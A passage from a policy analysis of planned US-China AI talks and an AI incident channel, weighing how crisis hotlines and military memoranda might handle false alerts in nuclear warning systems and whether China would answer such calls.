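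EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that the governments have not publicly defined an incident, said who would staff the channel, or explained what the recipient should do after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The channel could increase this risk if one side expected a call that the other did not think it had to make. For example, if a software fault disabled a Chinese satellite, China might interpret American silence as a sign of guilt.

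It is unclear whether the November session took place. As of 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported from Shenzhen came from a conversation between the presidents, not from the working session that the September texts describe.

Neither September text mentions nuclear or military systems. In a speech on 10 November, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings of serious incidents. He expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over consequential decisions. American officials could raise NC3 under the second topic, since a decision to use nuclear weapons is consequential. China's public summary did not list either topic, and so far the channel seems meant mainly for accidents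 with commercial models.

Xinhua says that the two armed forces separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", a promise that may be more useful for NC3. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) said the Chinese statement gave few details, but quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

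An AI fault in a warning system might not be covered by either arrangement. The AI channel may connect officials who know nothing about missile warning, and the published description of the military memorandum does not mention software. Washington could ask for a clause in the memorandum, modelled on the 1971 agreement, that covers false alerts and interference with warning systems. The clause would not need the word AI, so negotiators would not have to argue about definitions.

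### Leaks, empty talk and unanswered calls

Any exchange about warning systems can help an attacker. A government that reports interference with its software tells the intruder that the attack had an effect and roughly how long it took to notice. FAS worries about leaks even from AI tools that work on ageing warheads, far removed from any launch decision. National reviews are the safest measures in this respect because they don't have to disclose anything. Notifications can also limit what they reveal by being very short. "Our system produced a false alert at 02:25, and our forces are returning to normal" would reassure the other side without explaining what went wrong.

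A government preparing a strike could send the same sentence as a lie, so the recipient should treat it as one piece of evidence and keep watching its own sensors. That is easy for a country whose submarines would survive an attack, but much harder for one that thinks it must launch within minutes. Crisis channels and longer decision time therefore support each other.

Talks may also become a substitute for action. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the value both countries place on AI in their competition makes aggressive joint action very difficult. On the morning of the September summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and added that China agreed. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios,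 the White House science adviser, as writing that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A hotline would not conflict with either position, because it sets no rules for AI. But neither remark suggests much interest in going further, and the P5 have already shown that nuclear-armed states can hold a dialogue for years without results. The new dialogue could reasonably be judged by whether it soon produces something usable, such as a signed memorandum or a first test message. Domestic fail-safe reviews can go ahead in the meantime.

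The most serious doubt about crisis channels is whether China would answer. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach senior Chinese officials. In August 2022 China cancelled or suspended several military dialogues because House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had visited Taiwan. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and the two presidents agreed to restore high-level military contacts only that November. Some Chinese officials and scholars also see a reason not to answer, comparing crisis channels to seat belts that encourage a reckless driver. They argue that commanders of American ships and aircraft might take more risks near China if they knew they could always telephone.

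That argument applies to a line reserved for confrontations. It is weaker for routine messages between duty officers, which do not make American patrols any safer. Russia's conduct suggests that routine messages are also harder to give up, since Moscow kept sending launch notices after it had stopped most other cooperation on nuclear weapons. China could still suspend routine messages in a dispute. But in September 2024 it notified the United States before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific, even though no agreement required it to, presumably because its own launch risked being misunderstood.
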